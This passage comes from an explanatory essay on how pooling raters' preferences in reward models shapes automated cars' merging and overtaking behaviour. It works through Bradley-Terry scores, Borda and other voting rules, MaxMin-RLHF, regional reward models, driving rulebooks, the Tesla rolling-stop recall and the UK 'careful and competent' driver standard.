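Say that 80 percent of group A and 30 percent of group B prefer pushing in at the end of the ramp to waiting. (These figures are invented, like the others about merging and overtaking that follow.) If group A supplies 70 percent of the raters, the share of the whole pool that prefers pushing in is

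0.7 × 80% + 0.3 × 30% = 65%

The Bradley-Terry model converts the share p of raters who prefer one option to another into a score gap of ln(p / (1 − p)). If 65 percent prefer pushing in to waiting, the gap is +0.62, so the car learns to push in. If group A supplies 30 percent of the raters, the share drops to 45 percent and the gap to −0.20, so the car learns to wait.

| Raters from group A | Pool that prefers pushing in | Score gap |
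|---|---|---|
| 100% | 80% | +1.39 |
| 70% | 65% | +0.62 |
| 40% | 50% | 0 |
| 30% | 45% | −0.20 |
| 0% | 30% | −0.85 |

Each rater's opinions are the same in every row. A manager who hires more raters in one country because they are cheaper can change how the car merges into traffic, probably without knowing it. Raters are also weighted by how many comparisons they complete, so someone who works twice as fast counts twice as much.

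Training can exaggerate the result. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, a survey, give the formula for an ideally trained system, which for two maneuvers becomes

new odds of pushing in = old odds × exp(β × gap)

β is large when the developer only weakly penalizes straying from the original system. If the original system pushed in half the time and β is 5, the pool with 70 percent from group A produces a car that pushes in 96 percent of the time, and the pool with 30 percent produces one that pushes in 27 percent of the time. The car's behavior differs by 69 percentage points between the two pools, while the rate at which raters prefer pushing in differs by only 20.

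In *MaxMin-RLHF*, Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024) used GPT-4 to simulate two groups of users with different tastes in chatbot answers, then measured how the mix of the two groups affected a reward model. With equal numbers from each group, the model predicted 67 percent of the first group's choices and 70 percent of the second's. When the first group outnumbered the second ten to one, it predicted 72 percent of the first group's choices but only 42 percent of the second's, which is worse than the 50 percent expected from guessing.

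A developer could easily miss this because, on test users recruited in the same ten-to-one mix, the lopsided model would have scored about 69 percent overall, the same as the balanced model scored on a balanced test.

### Hidden context and the Borda count

*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) uses the term "hidden context" for anything that affects people's judgments but isn't an input to the reward model. The rater's home country is usually hidden context. For instance, the reward model in *The Ethical Decision Head* scores the scene and the car's action but has no input for which of the two annotators made the comparison.

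With two options, the pooled model follows the majority. Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that with three or more, it ranks them by Borda count, a voting rule that scores each option by the average probability that a rater prefers it to another option.

Suppose 60 percent of raters rank the maneuvers push, creep, wait, and the other 40 percent rank them creep, wait, push. Each row of the table shows how many raters prefer that maneuver to each of the others.

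| | Over pushing | Over creeping | Over waiting | Borda count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Push | – | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| Creep | 40% | – | 100% | 70% |
| Wait | 40% | 0% | – | 20% |

A Bradley-Terry model fitted to these choices ranks creeping first, although 60 percent of raters prefer pushing in to either alternative. The model scores creeping about 0.3 points above pushing in, so it predicts that 58 percent of raters would choose creeping over pushing in, but only 40 percent did.

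This happens because each maneuver gets only one score. Three scores can't reproduce all three percentages, but at the best fit they reproduce each maneuver's average. Halpern and colleagues trace this result to a 1929 paper on tournaments by the mathematician Ernst Zermelo.

Creeping may be a good choice here. Every rater ranks it first or second, while pushing in comes last for 40 percent of them, and a car that shares the road with everybody has reason to avoid what many people dislike. Critics of Borda usually say it favors bland options. On a ramp, creeping could also be worse in practice than either alternative, because it leaves nearby drivers unsure what the car will do.

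The result's dependence on which options the developer includes is harder to defend. If waiting is dropped, pushing in beats creeping 60 to 40. Pushing in also wins if the list contains four slightly different versions of creeping that raters like equally well. These versions split the wins when compared with one another, so each one's Borda count falls to 58 percent, while pushing in stays at 60.

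Driving data can easily contain such near-duplicates, like the many variants Rao and colleagues made of each recorded drive. Halpern and colleagues describe a remedy, which is to give less weight to options with many close neighbors. But someone has to decide what counts as close. Two merges half a second apart may be nearly identical on a map but very different for the driver behind.

Cleaning the data to remove noise can also change the voting rule, and with it the winner. Many developers of language models replace the votes on each pair with the majority's choice before training. Halpern and colleagues point out that this switches the rule from Borda to Copeland, which ranks options by how many head-to-head contests they win. Pushing in wins both of its contests, so it comes first under Copeland.

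Raters who understand the system can also exploit it. If the 60 percent who favor pushing in falsely claim to prefer waiting to creeping, creeping's Borda count falls to 40 percent, waiting's rises to 50 percent, and pushing in wins with 60 percent. Paid raters who watch hundreds of clips probably have little reason to do this, but residents rating the robotaxis on their own street might.

The theorem assumes unlimited comparisons between randomly chosen pairs and a reward model that can give any option any score. Real reward models are more restricted, and Halpern and colleagues cite a proof that a restricted model can even rank two options in the opposite order from the one all the raters prefer. Borda count is therefore a good but inexact guide to what pooling does.

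### Three regions and a cycle

With more groups, there may be no majority favorite at all. Consider three regions of equal size whose drivers rank the maneuvers as follows:

| Region | Best | Middle | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| North | Push | Creep | Wait |
| East | Creep | Wait | Push |
| South | Wait | Push | Creep |

Drivers in the South might object to creeping because they think a car should either go or stay put. Two of the three regions prefer pushing in to creeping, two prefer creeping to waiting, and two prefer waiting to pushing in. Whichever maneuver the car makes, two thirds of the raters would prefer the same alternative. A Bradley-Terry model gives all three maneuvers the same score and predicts an even split on every pair, so a developer might wrongly conclude that the raters have no preference.

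Voting rules can break a less symmetrical cycle in different places. Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues (2024), in *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback*, give an example with 23 voters and three options, which are labeled here as merges:

| Voters | Ranking |
|---|---|
| 4 | Push, creep, wait |
| 4 | Push, wait, creep |
| 9 | Creep, wait, push |
| 4 | Wait, push, creep |
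| 2 | Wait, creep, push |

Three reasonable voting rules select three different merges from the same rankings. Borda, with two points for first place and one for second, gives waiting 25 points, creeping 24 and pushing in 20. Instant runoff eliminates waiting, which has the fewest first places, and pushing in then beats creeping 12 to 11. Ranked pairs drops the narrowest majority, which is that same 12 to 11, so creeping wins.

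The economist Kenneth Arrow proved in 1951 that no rule for combining rankings of three or more options can meet all four of these conditions. The rule must produce a consistent overall ranking from any set of individual rankings. It must rank one option above another if everybody does. It must order any two options only by how people rank those two. And no single person can dictate the result. Borda doesn't meet the third condition, which is why dropping waiting from the list reversed the order of pushing in and creeping.

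According to Conitzer and colleagues, the general lesson of Arrow's theorem is to give up the property about pairs, and many usable rules do. The theorem doesn't show that all rules are equally bad or that cycles are common. If every rater has a favorite level of assertiveness and likes a merge less the further it is from that level, majority preferences can't form a cycle. Only the South's ranking breaks this pattern. No study has yet shown whether real drivers' rankings break it.

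The theorem is also about rankings, while Waymo's raters give marks. A developer can average marks without producing a cycle, but the average is fair only if an 8 means the same in every region. Averaging also rewards exaggeration. Conitzer and colleagues describe three people whose honest marks are 3, 6 and 6. If the first person gives a 0 instead, the average falls from 5 to 4, closer to that person's honest mark. The median stays at 6 either way, so it is the safer choice if raters have a stake in the result.

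Another response to a cycle is to choose at random. Halpern and colleagues describe "maximal lotteries", which in the three-region example would make the car push in, creep and wait a third of the time each. If one maneuver beats every other head to head, the lottery always picks it. This suits chatbots, which can give different answers to the same question. On a ramp, other drivers need to predict what the car will do, and the raters' votes don't account for how random choices make that harder.

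### Averaging paths instead of preferences

All of these rules choose among complete maneuvers. Averaging the trajectories is much worse. Suppose that after three seconds the car that pushes in is 24 metres along and 3 metres across, in the main lane, while the car that waits is 10 metres along and still on the ramp. The average is 17 metres along and 1.5 metres across, so the car straddles the lane marking at a middling speed. Even raters who like creeping wouldn't like this, because a car that creeps well stays out of the main lane until there is room.

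Software that copies human drivers can make this mistake if its training penalizes the squared distance from recorded drives, because the path with the smallest average squared distance is the mean of the recordings. Waymo's Rater Feedback Score would give the averaged path the minimum score of 4, because it lies far outside the trust regions of both rated trajectories.

A reward model usually avoids the problem because it scores each maneuver as a whole. But if its design assumes that quality changes smoothly with assertiveness, it may give the highest pooled score to a maneuver halfway between two groups' favorites, even if no rater ever saw one like it.

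### Changing the weights

A developer who doesn't want recruitment to decide the outcome can choose the weights deliberately. One simple option is to weight each region equally, which gives 55 percent for pushing in with groups A and B. But the result depends on how the developer defines the regions. If group B's territory counts as two regions with the same opinions, the figure falls to 47 percent and the car waits.

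Weighting by exposure means counting each group in proportion to how much it encounters the cars. If 90 percent of the fleet's driving takes place among group B, 35 percent of the weighted pool favors pushing in. This seems fairer than basing the weights on the hiring budget, but exposure could mean miles driven, passengers carried or people put at risk, and these measures can produce different weights. People in a newly opened market would also have almost no say in how the cars drive on their streets, unless the region had its own reward model.

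Chakraborty and colleagues instead propose protecting the worst-off group. Their method, MaxMin-RLHF, trains a reward model for each group and repeatedly improves the system for whichever group it currently serves worst. A simplified version for the merge measures a group's satisfaction as the share of its members who get the maneuver they prefer.

| The car | Group A satisfied | Group B satisfied | Worst-off group |
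|---|---|---|---|
| Always pushes in | 80% | 30% | 30% |
| Always waits | 20% | 70% | 20% |
| Does each half the time | 50% | 50% | 50% |

If the car has to behave consistently, this rule makes it push in, and would do so even if group B made up 99 percent of the population, because the rule ignores group size. If the car can vary its behavior, the rule makes it unpredictable. *MPO* (2025) shows that protecting the worst-off group amounts to taking a weighted average with the least favorable weights. Here those are 40 percent for group A and 60 percent for group B, the mix at which the pool is evenly split.

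MaxMin-RLHF did well in tests on language models. In one, 80 percent of the preference data favored film reviews with a positive tone and 20 percent favored short ones. Ordinary training produced positive but long reviews, while MaxMin-RLHF produced positive, short ones. In a larger test with simulated users, it served the minority far better than a single reward model trained on a ten-to-one mix of majority and minority data, and it served the majority no worse.

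This is less encouraging for driving than it looks, because a review can be both positive and short, but a car can't both push in and wait. When two groups want opposite things, the car can satisfy one group more only by satisfying the other less, or by choosing a third maneuver that both accept.

Developers don't need to know in advance who belongs to which group. Chakraborty and colleagues assigned each simulated user to the reward model that best predicted that user's choices, retrained each model on its assigned users' choices, and repeated both steps. After four rounds, every user was in the right group. Real drivers would be harder to sort, because opinions vary within a country and overlap with those elsewhere.

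### Keeping the disagreement in the model

A reward model can also record how much people disagree about a maneuver. Siththaranjan and colleagues replaced the single score with a distribution. In one version, each option a has an average score μ_a and a spread σ_a, and the probability that a rater prefers a to b is

P(a preferred to b) = Φ((μ_a − μ_b) / √(σ_a² + σ_b²))

where Φ is the cumulative bell curve. A maneuver that raters either love or hate should get a large spread.

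They tested this on comparisons of chatbot answers. Some raters had judged how helpful the answers were and others how harmless, but the model's input didn't include which. The model could attribute 89 percent of the variation in scores to the answers when trained on the helpfulness data and 77 percent when trained on the harmlessness data, but only 53 percent when trained on both. The drop showed that the raters had applied different standards. A developer could run the same check on driving by training one model on Malaysian ratings, one on German ratings and one on both.

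A system can also use the spread to be more cautious, by judging each option on the low end of its distribution. When the researchers tried this with prompts designed to elicit harmful answers, the model preferred the harmful answer in 13 percent of cases, compared with 25 percent for an ordinary reward model. A car trained this way would avoid maneuvers that some raters strongly dislike. It might also become very timid, since assertive driving is likely to divide people.

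Comparisons alone don't fully determine these distributions, because doubling every average and every spread leaves all the predicted choices unchanged. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) addresses the problem by adding coarse quality labels, and marks like those from Waymo's rubric could serve the same purpose in driving.

Another approach is to keep several reward models. *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (2025) trains a small set of them, each representing a consistent set of preferences, so that the weighted share of models ranking one option above another matches the share of raters who prefer it. If 65 percent of raters prefer pushing in, models with about 65 percent of the total weight should rank it higher. The developer doesn't have to define groups, which helps when driving cultures don't follow borders. But the car can do only one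 thing on the ramp, so the developer still has to choose a voting rule.

These methods work better when each rater gives more information. Halpern and colleagues report that, under certain assumptions, two comparisons per rater can be enough to tell indifferent raters from two opposed camps, while one is not. Bıyık had people rank several options because pairwise comparisons can fail to separate conflicting preferences, such as those for aggressive and timid driving.

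Asking people what they would accept also helps. *Hidden Consensus* (2026) warns that picking a single winner can hide other answers that raters find acceptable. For example, 60 percent of drivers might prefer pushing in, while 95 percent would be content with creeping. Some raters may also have no opinion, and *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) argues that developers should check for this before combining ratings.

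Researchers have tested these methods mostly on language models. The closest work on driving adapts the car to its user. *Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning for Adaptable Personalized Autonomous Driving* (2025) uses a fixed reward for basic driving skill and separate rewards for aggressiveness, comfort, speed and efficiency. The weights on those four vary at random during training, so one system can later follow whatever weights a user chooses. *Drive My Way* (2026) adjusts the balance of safety, efficiency and comfort to the driving style the user asks for aloud and to the traffic situation, and experts review the settings.

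Personalization settles disagreements between passengers by letting each choose the ride they like, but it doesn't help the driver behind, who has to brake for a car whose passenger chose "aggressive".

### Voting with Moral Machine data

In *A Voting-Based System for Ethical Decision Making*, Noothigattu, Gaikwad and colleagues (2017) tried to let people vote on a car's decisions. They started with 18.25 million choices made by 1.3 million visitors to the Moral Machine, a website about unavoidable fatal crashes. For each visitor, they estimated 23 weights for factors such as whether a character was a passenger, whether the character was crossing legally, and how many men, women or dogs would die.

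The researchers then averaged all 1.3 million sets of weights into one. When the car faces a dilemma, it adds up the weights for each possible outcome and picks the outcome with the highest total. They proved that, under their model, this choice would be a winner under Borda, Copeland and many other voting rules.

The rules agree in that result only because the averaging has already merged all the voters into one. A single set of weights can't produce a cycle, whatever the original voters thought.

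Like the Moral Machine's own averages, this one lets a minority with very firm preferences outweigh a majority that leans slightly the other way.

Noothigattu and colleagues checked the averaging by comparing its choices with a Borda vote among the individual models. The two agreed in 98.2 percent of tests with two options and 95.1 percent with ten. This shows that the averaging loses little information, but not that the individual models captured people's preferences accurately. Visitors made about 14 choices each, and even with 30 choices per voter, the method picked the right winner in simulations only 84 percent of the time.

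The researchers acknowledge this problem and others. Visitors may not have thought hard about their answers. The data include gender and profession, which many people think a car should ignore. They also leave out how likely and how severe injuries would be, though a car should surely consider both. The researchers meant the system to be used only when no technical measure could avoid the dilemma and no legal rule could settle it.

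Others object to deriving ethics from such data. *Grounding Value Alignment with Ethical Principles* (2019) criticizes a related model of Moral Machine answers, arguing that developers who leave out race and ethnicity to avoid building in prejudice make an ethical choice themselves, and that the resulting values are "neither culturally accurate nor ethically grounded". *Moral Dilemmas for Moral Machines* (2022) questions whether agreement with people's answers to dilemmas can show that a machine's decision is moral.

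These objections have less force for merging into traffic. Few people think there is a deep moral truth about who should yield on a ramp, and if drivers in a region mostly want cars to take turns, that is a good reason for a car to do so. The objection about leaving things out still applies, since a system that counts only gaps and delays does not account for rudeness.

### Making the choice explicit

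Conitzer and colleagues argue that developers should make such decisions openly, using social choice theory, the study of how groups combine individual opinions. Developers already use a voting rule whenever they pool ratings, so they may as well choose it deliberately. They suggest this would make systems fairer, more accurate on questions of fact, and more widely accepted.

One of its proposals would suit driving well. The developer trains a model to predict each person's ratings from characteristics such as home region and driving experience, then uses it to simulate the ratings of a representative sample of the people affected. The developer combines these ratings with a rule chosen for the purpose. A rater pool that is 70 percent group A would no longer be a problem, because the developer could recalculate the result for any other mix.

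Reweighting ratings by group requires a record of who gave each rating. Waymo's public dataset has no such record, so outsiders can't reweight it. Predictions for groups with few raters would also be little more than guesses, and no formula can determine the right mix of people.

### People who bear the risk but don't rate

Any rule a developer chooses combines the opinions of the people who did the rating, who are mostly drivers. The annotators in the Reasonable Crowd, for example, had to be experienced drivers. But the result also affects pedestrians and cyclists. Conitzer and colleagues would ideally take into account everyone the system affects, with others speaking for those who can't answer, such as small children.

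To show what can go wrong, Siththaranjan and colleagues describe a hypothetical chatbot that advises students applying to college. Most of its users come from well-off families and prefer not to read about grants for poorer students, so it learns to leave out the grants, which helps the majority slightly but hurts the minority a great deal.

Overtaking a cyclist is a similar case. Suppose 90 percent of motorists but only 20 percent of cyclists approve of passing with a metre to spare. In a pool with 95 percent motorists, 86.5 percent of raters approve. With equal numbers of each, 55 percent still do. Recruiting more cyclists therefore may not change the result, because a vote gives the same weight to the motorist who saves five seconds as to the cyclist who might be hit.

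Developers could at least ask raters to take different points of view. *Social Cohesion in Autonomous Driving* (2018) asked people which car they would prefer to ride in and which they would prefer to share the road with. *Principles and Reasons Behind Automated Vehicle Decisions in Ethically Ambiguous Everyday Scenarios* (2025) included a video of an automated car overtaking a cyclist and asked how much the car seemed to consider the intentions of three parties at seven moments.

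Raters' answers may well depend on whose point of view they take. Participants in *The social dilemma of autonomous vehicles* (2015) thought it morally better for a car to sacrifice its passengers to save a larger number of pedestrians. But *Towards Developing Socially Compliant Automated Vehicles* (2025), a review, describes a "striking mismatch" between what people consider best for society and what they prefer for themselves. The gap could be smaller in ordinary traffic, since Krügel and Uhl's German participants did not favor themselves when dividing small risks between road users.

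Limiting what raters can vote on may be a better protection. *Revealed Multi-Objective Utility Aggregation in Human Driving* (Sarkar, Larson and Czarnecki, 2023) compares two models of how a driver balances safety against progress. In one, the driver uses a weighted sum of the two. In the paper's example, a driver can either wait or turn in front of an oncoming car that is speeding up. Turning scores −0.9 for safety and 1 for progress, and waiting scores 0.5 and 0.1. Under this model, a driver who waits must put at least 39 percent of the weight on safety, because with any less, the time saved by turning outweighs the danger.

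In the other model, the driver judges an action only by its safety until it is safe enough, then by progress. A developer could apply this to ratings by ruling out any maneuver that exposes people outside the car to more than a set level of risk and letting raters choose among the rest. This might rule out passing the cyclist with a metre to spare, no matter how many motorists approved of it. Raters could probably still choose between creeping and waiting at the ramp.

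Somebody would still have to set the limit, and the hazard tests suggest that drivers in different countries would set it differently. Pedestrians and cyclists could have a much larger say in setting it than in choosing between two merges that are both safe for them.

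## Should each region have its own driving objective?

A developer can keep Malaysian and German ratings separate and give the cars in each country their own objective. Raters within a country would still disagree, but the number of German raters would no longer affect how a car merges in Kuala Lumpur. The developer would need data from every market, though, and would face a harder problem when local raters approve of a dangerous habit.

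### One reward model per country

Ullrich, Buchholz and colleagues (2025), in *A Concept for Efficient Scalability of Automated Driving*, propose the most direct version of this idea. They start with a driving model that has learned general skills in simulation. Experts score, from 0 to 1, how desirable trajectories in many scenes are in their country. The developer uses these scores in RLHF to produce one reward model and one driving model per country, then adapts each driving model to particular vehicles and their sensors.

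The proposal relies on driving being easier to judge than to do. Ullrich and colleagues compare this to Sudoku, where checking a finished grid takes much less work than filling one in. An expert only has to score some merges, rather than write down when a car may push in at the end of a ramp.

They also suggest that countries could develop their reward models independently of carmakers. A national body could then collect one set of scored trajectories for every manufacturer to use, and the public could look at the scenes and scores. This is the most attractive part of the proposal, since outsiders currently can't find out where Waymo's raters live.

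However, a single mark does not show what was wrong with a merge. A merge that scored 0.6 might be illegal, rude or slightly dangerous. Ullrich and colleagues consider it an advantage that experts can weigh law, culture and ethics together. But if a country changed its priority rule for ramps, experts would have to score the merges again, because nobody could tell which part of each mark to change. Separate deductions, like those in Waymo's rubric, would make such updates easier.

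The proposal is untested. Ullrich and colleagues assume that a good general model already exists, and they haven't collected any ratings. They argue that defensive driving works well among cautious drivers but much less well among aggressive ones, and that the reverse is true of aggressive driving. This is plausible, but they offer no measurements. They also don't say how many scenes a country would need or who would pay for them.

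It is also unclear how finely to divide the world. Ullrich and colleagues treat national borders as the natural boundary but suggest that similar countries, such as those in the European Union, could share a model. Greece and the Netherlands are both in the EU, yet they had the highest and lowest scores for aggressive violations in Özkan and colleagues' survey of six countries. Smaller regions would fit local customs better but require more raters. Detecting a gap between 80 and 65 percent support for one merge takes about 135 raters per group, so 50 regions would need 6,750 raters for that merge alone.

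### A shared core with local weights

Lu and colleagues reduce the need for local data by separating what drivers have in common from what differs between places. In their model, the value of taking action a in situation s is

Q(s, a) = w₁ψ₁(s, a) + w₂ψ₂(s, a) + … + w₁₂ψ₁₂(s, a)

A neural network calculates the 12 ψ values from the car's recent speed, its recent acceleration, and its time to collision with vehicles in eight directions. Time to collision is how long two vehicles would take to hit each other if neither changed speed. The 12 weights, w₁ to w₁₂, represent the local driving culture.

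The researchers set every weight to 1 and trained the network on recordings from German motorways. They then froze the network and adjusted only the 12 weights to fit recordings from another country. This takes far less data than training a whole network, and they used 1.33 percent of their Chinese data and 2.2 percent of their American data. If those shares apply to distance, they are roughly 87 km and 111 km of driving.

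The table shows how far each model's times to collision typically were from those of the recorded drivers.

| Model | Error in China | Error in the US |
|---|---|---|
| German model with local weights | 1.8 s | 0.42 s |
| German model, unchanged | 5.5 s | 5.3 s |
| Separate model, 80% of local data | 2.4 s | 3.4 s |
| Separate model, 30% of local data | 8.0 s | 11.4 s |

The model with local weights also changed lanes about as often as the recorded drivers did, in 32 percent of trajectories in China and 29 percent in the United States. Separate models trained on 5 percent of the local data changed lanes far too often, in 53 and 56 percent of trajectories, respectively.

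These results suggest that a small local sample can help a lot. However, some of the separate models' disadvantage may come from their different design and not from the missing German data, so the unchanged German model is a fairer comparison. A few of the published numbers look like copying errors. For example, the average errors in forward acceleration are identical to four decimal places in the Chinese and American sample cases.

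### Culture or congestion?

Lu and colleagues attribute the differences between their three sets of recordings to driving culture. Most cars in the German data traveled at 54 to 162 km/h, while speeds in the Chinese and American data were mostly below 90 km/h. But the average speeds of the three driving styles, converted here to km/h, suggest another explanation.

| Driving style | China | United States |
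|---|---|---|
| Conservative third | 8 km/h | 11 km/h |
| Moderate third | 24 km/h | 28 km/h |
| Aggressive third | 54 km/h | 46 km/h |

The drivers going 8 km/h on a highway were surely in traffic jams, since nobody drives that slowly there out of caution. The paper that Lu and colleagues cite for their Chinese data is also about congestion. Because they defined driving style by speed and acceleration, many of the "aggressive" drivers may simply have been the ones who weren't stuck in traffic.

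The German model provides further evidence, since it drove slowly in Chinese traffic without being adjusted to Chinese data. Its average speeds for the three styles were 2.2, 6.5 and 15.4 m/s, almost the same as the recorded 2.3, 6.7 and 15.1 m/s. The surrounding traffic probably determined its speed, but the model also uses the car's recent speed as an input, which may have kept it close to the recorded speeds.

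Some differences in acceleration and time to collision remained, and local weights reduced most of them. Those differences could be cultural, but stop-and-go traffic could also produce them. If traffic is the cause, a car whose weights reflect a traffic jam in China might drive oddly on an empty Chinese motorway. A better test would compare German and Chinese drivers in equally dense traffic, on roads with the same speed limit and number of lanes.

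The method also learns what drivers do, which may not be what they want from an automated car. A developer could apply the same idea to ratings by training one reward model on raters from everywhere and fitting a few local weights to the raters in each country. It is an open question whether 12 weights could capture a custom such as making room for merging cars.

### Borrowing from other regions

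Partial pooling is a standard statistical method for estimating many related quantities when some have little data. Each region's estimate combines its own average with the average of all regions:

estimate = B × local average + (1 − B) × overall average

B = τ² / (τ² + σ²/n)

Here n is the number of local raters, σ² is the variance of individual marks within a region, and τ² is the variance of the regions' true averages. B approaches 1 as a region gains raters, so the region's estimate depends less on other regions.

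Suppose pushing in gets an average mark of 8 across all regions and 9 from one region's raters, with τ² = 0.2 and σ² = 1.7 (all four numbers are invented).

| Local raters | Weight on local average (B) | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.19 | 8.2 |
| 10 | 0.54 | 8.5 |
| 100 | 0.92 | 8.9 |

A mark of 9 from two raters could easily be chance, so the estimate stays close to 8, but the same mark from a hundred raters almost certainly reflects local opinion.

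This method also makes it less important to draw the right boundaries. A developer doesn't have to decide beforehand whether Germany is one region or five, because the method can estimate averages for cities, countries and the world together. The more the cities in a country agree, the smaller the estimated variance between them, and the more the method pulls their estimates together.

However, a region with unusual customs and few raters gets an objective that mostly reflects other places, probably the rich countries where developers hire the most raters. Some differences also shouldn't be averaged. For example, two flashes of the headlights can mean thanks in one region and a warning in another, and averaging the two produces no useful meaning. Differences like this belong in a list of local rules.

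### An international rulebook with local additions

In *Liability, Ethics, and Culture-Aware Behavior Specification using Rulebooks* (2019), Censi, Slutsky and colleagues at nuTonomy, a self-driving car company, described a rulebook, a list of driving rules with an order of priority. Each rule measures how badly a trajectory breaks it, with zero meaning full compliance. A speed rule might count the seconds a car spends above the limit. One trajectory is at least as good as another if, for every rule it breaks more badly, the other breaks a higher-priority rule more badly.

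A rulebook doesn't have to rank every rule against every other. For example, an international rulebook could put collision risk at the top and, below it, two merging rules with no ranking between them.

| Rule | Push in | Creep | Wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collision risk above the permitted limit | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Braking forced on the driver behind (m/s²) | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Delay to the queue on the ramp (seconds) | 0 | 4 | 15 |

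The international rulebook doesn't rank these three maneuvers. A region's cars will wait if it ranks braking above delay, and push in if it ranks delay above braking. But if pushing in exceeded the limit on collision risk, a region couldn't make it the best choice by reordering the lower rules.

Creeping loses whichever rule ranks higher, because any difference on the higher rule outweighs every difference on the lower one. A region could instead rank the two rules equally and add their penalties. With five penalty points for each m/s² of braking and one for each second of delay, pushing in gets 10 points, creeping 9 and waiting 15, so creeping is best because it has the lowest total.

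Another option is to put braking first but ignore braking below a threshold. With a threshold of 0.5 m/s², the car waits. With 1.5, creeping and waiting both stay below the threshold, and the car creeps because that causes less delay. With 2.5, all three maneuvers stay below it, and the car pushes in. So a single number set locally can determine which maneuver the car chooses.

Censi and colleagues suggest using local data to learn numbers such as how much room to leave around an obstacle. They proved that regions can add details without reversing any ranking already in the shared rulebook. A region can do this by deciding the order of two unranked rules, combining rules of equal rank, or adding new rules at the lowest priority.

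This last condition requires a short international rulebook. The researchers count which side of the road to drive on as a regional rule, and that can't sensibly rank below passenger comfort. The shared rules would have to cover only basic safety, with each region adding its traffic law below them and its customs below that.

Rulebooks also take a lot of work. Censi and colleagues report that nuTonomy's cars used about 15 rules in a limited area, and they estimate that full coverage of Massachusetts or Singapore would take about 200, including one against scaring farm animals. Someone has to rank these rules. The researchers argue that, after public discussion, national regulations should set the priorities that concern safety and liability rather than leaving them to engineers.

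### When a local habit is dangerous

The main objection to regional objectives is that local driving may be dangerous and raters used to it may approve of it. Malaysian drivers reported fewer hazards than British drivers in Lim and colleagues' tests. If Malaysian raters also excuse more near misses, a reward model trained on their ratings will penalize risky merges less in a country where the roads are already more dangerous than Britain's. Driving style explains only part of the difference in crashes between countries, so many local habits may be harmless, but raters' approval doesn't show which ones.

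Driving habits can also change faster than a training set is updated. In Xi'an, hardly any drivers yielded at zebra crossings before the 2017 campaign, but most did during it. A car trained on the earlier driving would soon have been at odds with other drivers as well as the law. A large fleet might prolong a bad habit, because all its cars would repeat it.

Tesla's "rolling stop" is an example of a developer building a common driving habit into its software. Many American drivers slow down at a stop sign but don't stop completely if nobody is around. According to the *Part 573 Safety Recall Report* (2022) that Tesla submitted to NHTSA, the US road safety regulator, the company introduced a version of this behavior in October 2020 for some users of its Full Self-Driving software. With the setting on, the car could pass through an all-way stop at up to 5.6 mph (9 km/h). It did so only if it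 detected no relevant moving cars, pedestrians or cyclists nearby, visibility was good, and every road into the intersection had a speed limit of 30 mph or less.

Tesla met the regulator on January 10 and 19, 2022, and decided on January 20 to recall the software. The recall covered 53,822 vehicles, and an over-the-air update disabled the function. Tesla knew of no crashes or injuries connected with it. Tesla's *Update Vehicle Firmware to Disable FSD Beta “Rolling Stop” Functionality* describes the recall as proactive, which is generous because Tesla decided on it after two meetings with the regulator.

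According to the report, slow rolling stops may increase the risk of crashes, but the case doesn't prove that they cause them. It does show that a driving function may be withdrawn even if it copies a common habit and comes with a list of precautions.

Human ratings would not necessarily have prevented it. Under Waymo's rubric, a rater who considers a full stop at an empty intersection too cautious would give it a 9. The same rater would give a rolling stop an 8 if they deducted two points for illegality, but a 10 if they thought the violation too ordinary to count. A reward model trained on ratings from enough people who overlook the violation would score the illegal rolling stop higher than the full stop.

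A year later, Fortune (2023) reported a recall of all 362,758 vehicles with the software, and the regulator's examples of unsafe behavior again included failing to stop completely.

### Careful and competent drivers

Lawmakers can respond to this objection by setting a standard above ordinary local driving. Great Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires safety principles meant to make self-driving vehicles at least as safe as "careful and competent" human drivers. The UK government's consultation *Automated vehicles* (June 17, 2026) contains ten draft principles, which ministers would use when deciding whether a vehicle may drive itself on public roads.

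The draft treats "careful and competent" as a higher standard than the average driver, since the average includes drunk or distracted drivers. It describes behavior, such as following traffic law and the Highway Code, responding to hazards early, and driving in a way that other road users understand. It sets no numerical target, partly because the first British fleets will be too small to produce reliable crash statistics.

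The tenth principle, the most relevant to regional objectives, is that vehicles should take account of the territory where they operate. If a developer uses data from human drivers to show that a vehicle is safe, the data should come from comparable places and sufficiently represent British drivers who are unimpaired, undistracted and "follow traffic rules". Recordings of American drivers would probably not be enough on their own, and neither would recordings of British drivers who routinely speed. The draft doesn't say whether the same applies to people who rate driving, but it would seem inconsistent to exclude habitual speeders' recordings and accept their ratings.

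The standard doesn't determine what a driver should do on the ramp. A careful driver might wait, while a competent one might find a gap without holding up the queue. Participants in six public workshops for the government also found the phrase somewhat ambiguous, although they could readily describe how such a driver behaves. The consultation's closing date is September 9, 2026, according to the law firm CMS, so the wording may still change before the principles take effect.

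Other countries may apply similar words differently. A draft United Nations regulation, which could come into force in early 2027, also refers to a competent and careful driver. According to the UK consultation, the Dutch vehicle authority is considering defining such a driver, for automated lane keeping, as someone good enough to enter the national training program for driving examiners. British officials have likewise adapted their examiners' assessment framework for automated vehicles. If each country relies on its own examiners, regional differences will return in how they apply the standard.

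Examiners could still be useful raters. They already share a written standard, and they would presumably mark down an illegal habit however common it was. Developers would have to check whether examiners also tolerate harmless customs that aren't in the manual.

### When a car ignores local expectations

Supporters of local adaptation reply that a car can also cause trouble by driving too differently from everyone else. If a merging car brakes when other drivers expect it to go, the driver behind may hit it. If it waits for a gap that never comes, it blocks the ramp and tempts others to overtake dangerously.

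There is less direct evidence than one might expect that overly cautious automated cars cause problems for other drivers. Waymo has said that overly passive cars become disruptive, but it was defending its new, more assertive driving style. One respondent quoted in the UK consultation warned that people might drive more aggressively around an automated car that seemed too cautious. Both are opinions given without counts of rear-end collisions or blocked roads.

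Crash records give some reason to doubt that caution is very dangerous overall. The consultation cites peer-reviewed research by Waymo, which found 85 percent fewer serious-injury crashes than with human drivers over 56.7 million driverless miles in the United States up to January 2025. A reduction this large would be hard to explain if Waymo's caution had regularly led to serious crashes. But minor rear-end collisions and traffic jams would hardly affect that figure, and American results don't show what would happen where drivers leave shorter gaps.

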